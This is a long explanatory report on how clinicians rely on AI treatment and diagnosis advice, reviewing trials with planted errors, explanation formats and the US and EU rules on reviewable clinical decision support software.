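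Clinicians can also approve of an explanation without understanding it well. Most of the heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised SHAP charts, often because the top-ranked measurement was the one they expected. One of them said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Like the intensive care staff who compared conflicting explanations of the same alert, they were judging whether the reasons fitted their experience. The reasons for departing from a guideline often will not, since the software may be responding to something clinicians do not expect to matter. Clinicians would then resist the departure whether or not it was sound.

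### Why ratings of usefulness did not predict influence

Developers often ask clinicians how useful they found an explanation, because a questionnaire costs far less than a simulation. The answers have not predicted behaviour well. In the 2023 study, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not prescribe doses closer to the AI's. In the simulation suite, doctors' ratings of the four explanations were unrelated to how often they looked at them. In the antidepressant experiment, the clinicians who knew most about machine learning rated the AI's advice as more helpful than others did, but followed it least.

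The ratings didn't predict the explanation's effect, probably in part because that effect was close to zero. In the 2023 study, the explanation hardly changed the doses doctors chose beyond what the recommendation had already done. The doctors also gave only one overall rating at the end, although an explanation might have helped with one patient and been irrelevant to the next.

How useful doctors find an explanation is also different from how much the AI's advice influences them. A doctor who has already chosen 0.20 µg/kg/min and sees the AI recommend the same dose for reasons she shares may find the explanation very useful and change nothing. Many clinicians in the antibiotic trial described this kind of reassurance. Another doctor may think the explanation is poor and still move towards the recommended dose, because it is hard to forget a number after seeing it.

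Clinicians may not notice such a shift in themselves. Half of those in the antibiotic trial disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, although the group switched fewer patients when it had the tools. Some were surely right, since a group's average can change without everyone changing. But clinicians who don't notice an influence can't correct for it or report it on a form.

The link between trust and acceptance in the transfusion study does not contradict this. Clinicians who have just changed their decision to match the software have a reason to call it trustworthy, so accepting the advice could have raised their trust ratings as easily as trust could have led them to accept it. Even if trust came first, it would predict agreement with bad advice as well as good.

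A better test would record doctors' decisions. In the eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues sketch an experiment with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If good explanations help, doctors who see them should reject more of the unsafe advice without rejecting more of the safe advice. To cover departures from guidelines, the experiment would also need advice that contradicts the guideline but is right for the patient. Researchers would have to choose a treatment decision where experts already agree that the exception is right. Sepsis dosing would be a poor choice because, as Festor and colleagues note, the best doses of fluid and vasopressor for an individual patient remain unknown.

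## How written explanations affect reliance on wrong advice

A language model can attach an argument to its advice. Suppose one recommends only 10 mL/kg of fluid for a man in septic shock and writes that, although the sepsis guideline suggests at least 30 mL/kg, his heart failure makes a smaller volume safer. A bar chart explaining the same advice might show only a long bar labelled "heart failure". The written explanation gives the doctor an authority, a fact about the patient and a mechanism she already believes in. The word "although" also makes the departure from the guideline sound considered, even though a model can write it without having weighed anything.

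Prose can also make an error easier to catch because, unlike a bar chart, it contains claims that a doctor can check. If the model writes that the guideline exempts everyone with heart failure, the doctor can look that up.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured wording makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Wrong advice can sharply reduce accuracy even without a written explanation. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms beside a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. To measure the wording's effect, researchers have to show the same wrong advice with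 and without it.

### Skin lesions with and without a written explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison using photographs of skin, and tested diagnosis rather than treatment. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Participants saw the AI's diagnosis in one of four forms: with only a confidence score, with a heat map of the areas that influenced it, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and half to see the AI's first.

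In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The table gives the change from people's own first answers, in percentage points.

| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
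| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the largest effect, both helpful and harmful. It did more harm than the confidence score alone, though the difference was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035). The explanations more often applied a real criterion to something ambiguous, and rarely invented features. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation wrongly described the mole as meeting melanoma criteria, such as having two halves that did not match. Someone without medical training could easily find that convincing.

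The written explanation comes out ahead in the last column only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the confidence score alone, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the text would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A model's departures from a guideline could easily be right less often than that, even if its advice as a whole is right much more often. The text would then help readers on average across all cases but hurt them in the cases where they most need to judge the advice.

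In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task: naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on accuracy with any of the four displays.

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice, but the result is weaker than it sounds because their physicians started at 11.5% accuracy and had little to lose. For example, a physician shown a photograph of a skin lymphoma might first enter eczema, then switch to the AI's wrong suggestion of pityriasis rosea, a usually harmless rash. The AI has changed the diagnosis, but both answers are wrong, so measured accuracy stays the same. The experienced mammogram readers started with much higher accuracy and lost a lot of it. The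 physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

To separate expertise from task difficulty, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only on images the AI got right. That definition has a similar problem, because someone who cannot diagnose the two or three images the AI gets wrong counts as deferential even if they ignored the AI completely. Given this definition, it is also unsurprising that deferential participants scored lower before they saw any advice.

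Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their estimated gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians seemed to judge their own answers better with the explanation, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Specialists may gain more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised 76 dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points over AI advice alone.

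The researchers knew the correct answer for each photograph of a mole. A doctor considering a departure from a guideline often has no such answer to find, but unlike the participants, she has the patient's history and can examine him. The effects may therefore not be the same size in treatment decisions, although a plausible reason can probably support a wrong conclusion there too.

### Management decisions with GPT-4

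The largest effect on treatment planning in these trials was favourable. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) randomised 92 physicians, 46 per arm, to GPT-4 plus their usual resources or to their usual resources alone. The physicians worked through five cases based on real patients. Experts wrote the scoring rules, which covered choices of tests and treatments as well as the patient's circumstances.

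Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so physicians using it did no better than the model, though the interval around that comparison was wide.

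Management questions often have several defensible answers. The paper gives the example of a 2 cm lung nodule found by chance. An immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to return, while repeat scans may suit one with a short life expectancy. A good language model could plausibly help a physician remember these considerations.

The trial provides less evidence about wrong advice because the researchers planted no errors and the scoring gave credit for appropriate answers without deducting points for bad ones. A physician who copied four sensible steps and one dangerous one could still score well. Reviewers partly filled this gap by rating harm separately. They judged that 7.7% of answers in the GPT-4 group and 7.5% in the other group could cause severe harm. GPT-4 apparently made the plans more complete but not safer.

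An earlier trial of diagnosis, by Goh and colleagues, had a less encouraging result. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this trial, in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from −4 to 8 points.

### Trials with planted errors

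In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a trial that put deliberate errors in ChatGPT's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise language models. One group had access to the model's original answers, and the other had access to answers with errors in three of the six cases.

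The group given the original answers scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given answers altered to include errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed answers lowered the accuracy of physicians' top diagnoses by 18.3 percentage points.

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in reasoning score on those cases would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been even larger among physicians who read a flawed answer.

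The trial had no group working without AI, however, so it cannot show how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done with none. Some of the 14-point difference may come from losing the help of correct advice rather than from believing wrong advice. Physicians who ignored the flawed advice and struggled alone would also have lowered their group's average. The trial does show that the quality of the advice still matters after training.

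In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about written reasoning. In the study, 101 US radiologists each received 20 published cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers, with any errors left in, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

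Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice do not fit that explanation well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often whether it came with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) or as a single diagnosis (30.6%). With the ranked list, they followed the wrong top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. The comparison is rough because asking GPT-4 for a different format changed which cases it got wrong.

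Part of the 12.2 points probably reflects better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The researchers still found an advantage for the reasoning format after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. But when they kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. They point out that this also removed cases where the AI could have made the most difference. The study is stronger evidence for asking a model to reason before it answers than for showing doctors the reasoning as a safeguard.

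### Conversation, recommendation screens and voice

A written rationale doesn't protect against wrong advice if clinicians only skim it to see whether they agree, as many seem to do. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 clinicians who thought aloud while working through complex cases and were interviewed about three ways of using AI: typing to a language model, viewing its recommendation laid out on a screen, and speaking or listening to a voice system.

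When the clinicians conversed with the model, they described the case in detail but used the model mostly to look things up or confirm a view. They scanned the answer, picked out one cue that supported their view and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. Doctors are used to writing referrals, and writing one makes them set out the problem before they read someone else's answer.

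Clinicians could inspect and criticise the reasoning more quickly when screens laid it out visually than when they read it in paragraphs. They found voice disruptive because it competed with their other tasks for attention. They also disliked probabilistic language and information hidden behind several layers of menus.

With only twelve participants, the study could not establish which interface leads to better decisions, and it was not meant to measure that. Its observations suggest why an explanation may fail to protect against wrong advice. A clinician looking for one confirming detail will usually find it in a fluent paragraph. If she reads that a patient has heart failure and remembers that he does, she may stop reading before the false claim about the guideline in the next sentence.

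### Recording one's own decision first

The skin study tested this remedy by randomising participants to answer before or after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Final accuracy was about the same either way, but seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants in most groups. The largest rise among physicians, 19.0 percentage points, came with written explanations. However, the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so that rise amounts to three or four people.

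Spitzer and colleagues cite contrasting research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. The two findings are compatible because a doctor who has committed to an answer is harder to sway, whether the advice is good or bad. Recording a decision before seeing the advice therefore makes most sense where the advice is often wrong or a mistake would be serious. Both may be true when an AI departs from a strong guideline recommendation.

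A recorded plan can also be compared with the model's output. Barone and colleagues propose a workflow for examining disagreements between the clinician's judgement and that output, which they say still needs testing in practice. In the fluid example, the doctor would enter 30 mL/kg and her reason before seeing the model's 10. If she changed her mind, the hospital could later find out which new fact had persuaded her. Zewe reports a related suggestion from the skin study, that users give their own hypothesis before the AI suggests other possibilities.

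### Showing evidence against the advice

Based on their results, Xu and colleagues suggest that software could show similar cases or conflicting features when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Their experiment did not test this suggestion.

The ranked list in the radiology study offered four alternatives to the model's top diagnosis, yet radiologists followed that diagnosis more often when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five may look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses. The list also gave reasons for each diagnosis rather than reasons to doubt the first one.

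For the man in septic shock, a useful objection would be specific, such as "Last month's heart scan was normal; the diagnosis of heart failure dates from 2019." A vague line saying that some patients need more fluid would only make the explanation longer and perhaps make it seem fairer. If the same model writes the advice and the objection, it may overlook the same fact in both. A separate search of the record for facts that contradict the stated reason would be a better safeguard. Researchers could test it by planting false patient facts and counting how many of them doctors catch.

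### Showing the guideline passage beside the departure

To counter false claims about the guideline, the screen would show its current text on fluid in the first three hours beside the AI's recommendation of 10 mL/kg. This would include the remark about considering the individual patient, and the strength and certainty of the guideline's recommendation. The doctor could see at once that the guideline can allow a smaller volume but does not exempt all patients with heart failure.

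The evidence that showing guideline advice beside the AI's reduces reliance on wrong advice is indirect. In the UK antibiotic trial, clinicians who saw both often kept to their own decision when the AI was wrong, but the trial did not isolate the effect of the guideline. They also rarely opened the optional pages of explanation, and Rahdari and colleagues observed a dislike of layered menus. Together, these two findings are a good reason to put the guideline advice on the first screen.

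The quoted passage can't correct a false claim about the patient and may make it more convincing. A genuine quotation about patients with heart failure seems to support the advice, but it is irrelevant if this patient's heart is healthy. Like the guideline tool in the antibiotic trial, the passage could also discourage doctors from departing from guidelines when they have good reason to.

### Stating uncertainty

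*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the best direct evidence for any of the four remedies. It reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the mean of scores from three language models from different families.

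Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they got both cues together, the trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure contributed. The higher overall score could also mean that physicians were more cautious about wrong advice, more willing to use right advice, or both.

The case-by-case rating may have worked partly because it came from other models. Barone and colleagues report research in which models tended to overstate their own confidence. In the skin study, lay people who saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence score still lost 14.6 points when the diagnosis was wrong. A confidence score is evidently not enough if it is high when the AI is wrong, or if readers don't know how to use it.

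Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, which made warnings unusually valuable. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, about 89% of red lights are correct warnings. If 5% are wrong, that share falls to about 30%, and clinicians may learn to ignore the red lights.

The choice of raters matters even more when the advice departs from guidelines. Three models that learned from the same guidelines may give a low score to any advice that contradicts them, including the smaller volume of fluid for a patient whose heart really is failing. A red light would then mean only that the advice is unusual, which the doctor could already see from the guideline. The models may also give a high score to an error that all of them share.

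## What regulators require clinicians to be able to check

Showing the guideline passage beside a departure, or warning that the advice is uncertain, takes extra work and may make the product look less impressive, but US law gives developers a reason to do some of this. Software that recommends treatments can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The software is not regulated as a device if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and it meets three other conditions.

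### The four US criteria

Congress created the exemption in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency explains how it reads the law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version from 6 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
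2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

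The exemption does not require the advice to match a guideline or to improve patients' health. An exempt product can reach hospitals without the FDA examining whether patients do better on its advice, and the clinician's own review takes the place of that examination. Congress did allow the health secretary to return a type of software to regulation, after notice and a comment period, if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

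The limit on signals and patterns excludes more software than one might expect. A single potassium result is medical information, but readings every few minutes from a glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA admits a continuum between the two, and its examples are hard to reconcile. Software that analyses repeated troponin tests (a blood marker of heart damage) over 24 hours fails, while software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can pass. Software applying the British criteria for switching from intravenous to oral antibiotics, which require 24 hours of acceptable temperatures and a falling CRP, could plausibly pass or fail.

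The agency accepts recommendations that list treatment options, even in ranked order, but not those that give a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive."

### What the developer has to disclose

To meet the requirement for independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the data the software needs, how staff should obtain them, and how good they must be
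- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The FDA also recommends that developers identify their sources, with a date or version for each guideline, and begin with the information that matters most to the decision. These recommendations apply to all software, however complex and whether or not it is proprietary. They are not binding, so a developer can choose another approach that satisfies the law.

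For an 82-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and a creatinine of 1.6, software that recommends the reduced dose of apixaban could name the version of the drug's label, list its three criteria and show that he meets two of them. If his weight hasn't been recorded, the software should flag that. His weight doesn't affect his dose, because his age and creatinine are enough to qualify him for the reduction, but weight would decide the dose for an 82-year-old with a normal creatinine.

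A clinician with that display can check the patient facts and the source, but not whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it does not ask developers to test this, for example by changing the creatinine value and running the software again. Such testing matters most for language models, whose written reasons may have had no influence on their advice. The guidance refers to "AI/ML techniques" but does not mention language models, so it is unclear whether the agency would accept a model's written reasons as the basis for a recommendation.

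### Why urgent decisions fail

The FDA considers that software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the requirement for independent review, even with full disclosure, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The agency cites automation bias and argues that urgency makes it worse. It divides the bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared).

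The same function can therefore be exempt in one setting and regulated in another. Software that suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain can be exempt, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury cannot. The agency also treats predictions of future heart attacks and strokes differently from predictions for the next 24 hours. It does not define "time-critical" in minutes or hours.

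Its reasoning is sensible, but lack of time is only one reason people fail to review advice. The intensive care doctors in the London simulation were under no time pressure, and some still failed to stop unsafe doses.

### Advice without a guideline behind it

Three of the FDA's examples concern software that lists treatments for a non-urgent decision. They differ in the basis for the list and in how much of that basis the clinician can see.

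| | Kidney failure | Cancer drugs | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | List of treatment options | Ranked list of approved drugs | Ranked list of authorised treatments |
| Basis | Practice guidelines | Outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies | Outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies |
| What the clinician can see | The guidelines, how the patient matches their criteria, any missing data | Full study reports, the strength of each study, the studies closest to this patient, drug warnings | The patient data used, but not the full reports, the closest studies or the drug warnings |
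| Result | Can be exempt | Can be exempt | Regulated as a device |

The cancer and depression tools work in much the same way, but their results differ because their makers disclose different information. Neither uses a guideline, so a tool that ranks a drug above the guideline's first choice can qualify, as long as the clinician can read the studies behind the ranking and see why they apply to the patient.

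Such a tool can depart only so far from guidelines. The cancer example covers only drugs that the FDA has approved for the patient's type of cancer, so the software changes their order without proposing anything new. The agency also expects the information to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", which include peer-reviewed studies as well as guidelines. A model that relied on an unpublished pattern in one hospital's records would have trouble meeting that standard, even if its developers disclosed it.

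The closest example to a model trained on patient records is a tool that lists follow-up options after a mammogram report. It was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The decision is not urgent, but the tool fails because clinicians cannot tell which inputs it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. This implies that a similar tool might pass if its makers disclosed all three.

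Developers could use a chart of feature attributions to supply the key variables, but explanation methods can rank the same model's inputs differently. The guidance does not specify which method to use or how to test its accuracy. Two products using the same model could therefore disclose conflicting "key variables", and the guidance gives no clear reason why either would fail.

### When the software gives one recommendation

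A single recommendation looks more like an instruction than a list of options does. In its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA treated software that recommended one specific treatment as a device. The agency still reads the law that way, but since January 2026 it has said that it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

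A good argument for the change is that exempting lists but not single answers gives developers a reason to pad an answer with inferior alternatives. Lists also may not make clinicians more careful. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, readers followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it came first in a ranked list, though the comparison was rough.

However, the developer is the first to judge that only one option is appropriate, and the guidance does not explain how to make that judgement. The discretion is also only a statement of how the agency intends to act, and the agency can change it more easily than Congress can change the law.

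The discretion is a poor fit for recommendations that depart from guidelines. If a hospital's protocol calls for one antibiotic and the software recommends another, the developer would have to argue that the protocol's drug is clinically inappropriate for this patient. That may be true if the patient is allergic to it. If the developer claims only that the software's choice works better, there are at least two appropriate options, and the discretion does not seem to apply. It would be safer for the developer to provide a ranked list that includes the protocol's drug, which would also show the clinician what the software is departing from. This is an inference from the wording, since the agency does not discuss departures.

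### A sepsis dosing rule under the criteria

The guidance has no example of software that times or doses vasopressors, so readers have to infer from its other examples how it applies to OVISS, the hourly rule for starting vasopressin.

| Criterion | Likely result for the rule | Closest FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| No signals or patterns | Fails, because it uses hourly measurements such as blood pressure | Software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings: a device |
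| Medical information only | Fails for the same reason | The same software |
| Recommendations rather than directives | Probably fails, because it gives one instruction | Software that indicates whether to start a drug for a suspected stroke: a device |
| Independent review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm: a device |

A developer could contest parts of this, since doctors often take hours to decide on vasopressin and staff may enter blood pressures in the record one at a time. But the rule has to meet every criterion, and it is hard to argue that a treatment for shock isn't urgent when the software reconsiders it every hour. Publishing the reward function, the training data and a SHAP chart for every patient would not change the result.

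A rule that fails the criteria is still allowed, but its maker would have to satisfy the FDA's requirements for devices. Reviewers could then ask about the confounding in the study and the VASSPR trial's finding of no benefit from a lower threshold. Even then, the agency clears many devices without a trial that measures patients' outcomes, because they are similar to one already on the market.

### What the guidance leaves open

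The legal test is whether software is *intended* to enable independent review. A developer can meet that test by linking to full study reports that nobody opens. The FDA recommends a layout that avoids information overload and says some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no minimum for how many users should find the basis for a recommendation, understand it or spot an error in it. Clinicians in the UK antibiotic trial rarely opened the AI's explanation.

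A usability test could measure whether disclosure helps clinicians catch mistakes, which is what the law is meant to achieve. The developer would plant wrong recommendations whose disclosed basis reveals the mistake, such as reliance on an outdated guideline or a study of different patients, and count how many clinicians catch them. A product that discloses everything but fails this test would still seem to comply with the letter of the guidance.

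Another gap concerns software that does more than advise. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, with a boundary between giving advice and preparing an order that is ready to carry out. Software just above that boundary would need explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the order goes ahead, while software at the two highest levels could act without a clinician approving each case at the time. In its examples, the FDA repeatedly says that a clinician should review, revise and finalise the output, but this could describe an hour's thought or one click on a pre-filled prescription. The single click is more worrying when the software departs from a guideline, because the clinician would otherwise have chosen the guideline's treatment out of habit.

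### Model cards in health records

Separate US rules cover the record systems in which much of this software runs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary, but providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

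Since January 2025, a certified system that supplies a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes", often called a model card, available to users. They include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to reach a plain-language version, whether it is displayed directly, found by drilling down or opened through a link. The company that supplies the tool as part of its certified product is responsible for this, even if another party developed the tool.

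ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) gives a shorter list of attributes for tools based on published evidence, including a bibliographic citation of the research or guideline behind the tool. That citation may be the most useful item for a clinician faced with a recommendation that departs from guidelines.

Both requirements are about to end. ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes every source attribute for both predictive and evidence-based tools, effective 28 December. It also removes developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that ONC kept a requirement that users be able to give feedback on evidence-based tools.

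#### The argument over their removal

ONC's main reason is that developers reported that clinicians made little use of the model cards. It also cited the cost of compliance and argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The health department expects all of HTI-5, which covers much more than model cards, to save more than $1.5 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record systems, welcomed the rule in general terms but did not mention the cards.

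Hospitals mostly opposed changing the decision-support requirements. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them as they were. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician groups also objected that the work of vetting AI would shift to them.

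A blog essay, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), concedes that few clinicians read the card at the bedside but argues that a hospital's AI committee could consult it before buying a tool and later use it to compare the vendor's promises with the tool's performance. This is the better argument, because a doctor on a night shift has no use for a description of the training data, so the fact that she doesn't open the card is little evidence about whether the purchasing committee needed it. Neither side seems to have measured how often committees used the cards, and ONC's evidence came from the companies that had to produce them.

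Nonalgorithmic also draws on a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to authorise treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review. This makes a stronger case for recording how often people overturn a system's output than for model cards, since a card written before the pilot could not have included those numbers.

A treatment tool avoids FDA review by letting clinicians examine the basis for its recommendations, so its maker has a reason to disclose the guideline and the validation studies. The essay therefore goes too far in calling the anti-discrimination rule the only federal minimum requirement for tools outside FDA review. But makers normally decide for themselves whether they qualify, and the FDA may never check. A hospital can require the information in its purchase contract, though this will be easier for a large hospital than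 for a small clinic. ONC may also address AI oversight again in its next set of rules.

### The European Union

EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption, so software can be a medical device even if the doctor can review the reasons for its recommendations. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect problems such as drug interactions and excessive doses for a medical purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do, and an outside body has to assess it before sale.

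The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. Most AI that recommends treatments will meet these conditions and therefore be high-risk, whether it follows a guideline or departs from it.

#### Transparency and human oversight

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. The phrase "where applicable" makes it unclear whether a system that cannot explain an individual recommendation breaks the rule.

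Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties would also cover a sepsis dosing rule, since urgency gives no exemption. The EU therefore requires effective oversight in a situation where the FDA assumes that a clinician has no time for it. Even with so little time, a bedside doctor could meet the duties if oversight means being able to stop a dangerous dose, but not if it means reviewing the reasons for every recommendation.

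None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved the Act's start date for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It set a date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III. The requirements may change again before they start, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

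#### Does the right to explanation reach medical devices?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) says the Act requires users of high-risk systems to explain such decisions, and concludes that patients have a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations.

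Article 86 covers only decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with one exception, and only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A system that recommends vasopressin or a cancer drug is not on the list, and is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Serious harm to health does not by itself bring a decision based on such a system under Article 86.

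Annex III includes some health software: systems for triaging emergency patients, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. A triage tool could also be a medical device, and patients assessed with it could then rely on Article 86, but not for most treatment advice.

Even where the right applies, it covers the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might satisfy this by explaining that software recommended the smaller volume of fluid and the doctor agreed because of the patient's heart failure. That explanation could be true even if the software's recommendation was not based on the patient's heart failure.

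#### GDPR case law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, may go further. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar points out that because a clinician usually makes the final decision, the human oversight meant to protect patients may also remove their claim to an explanation.

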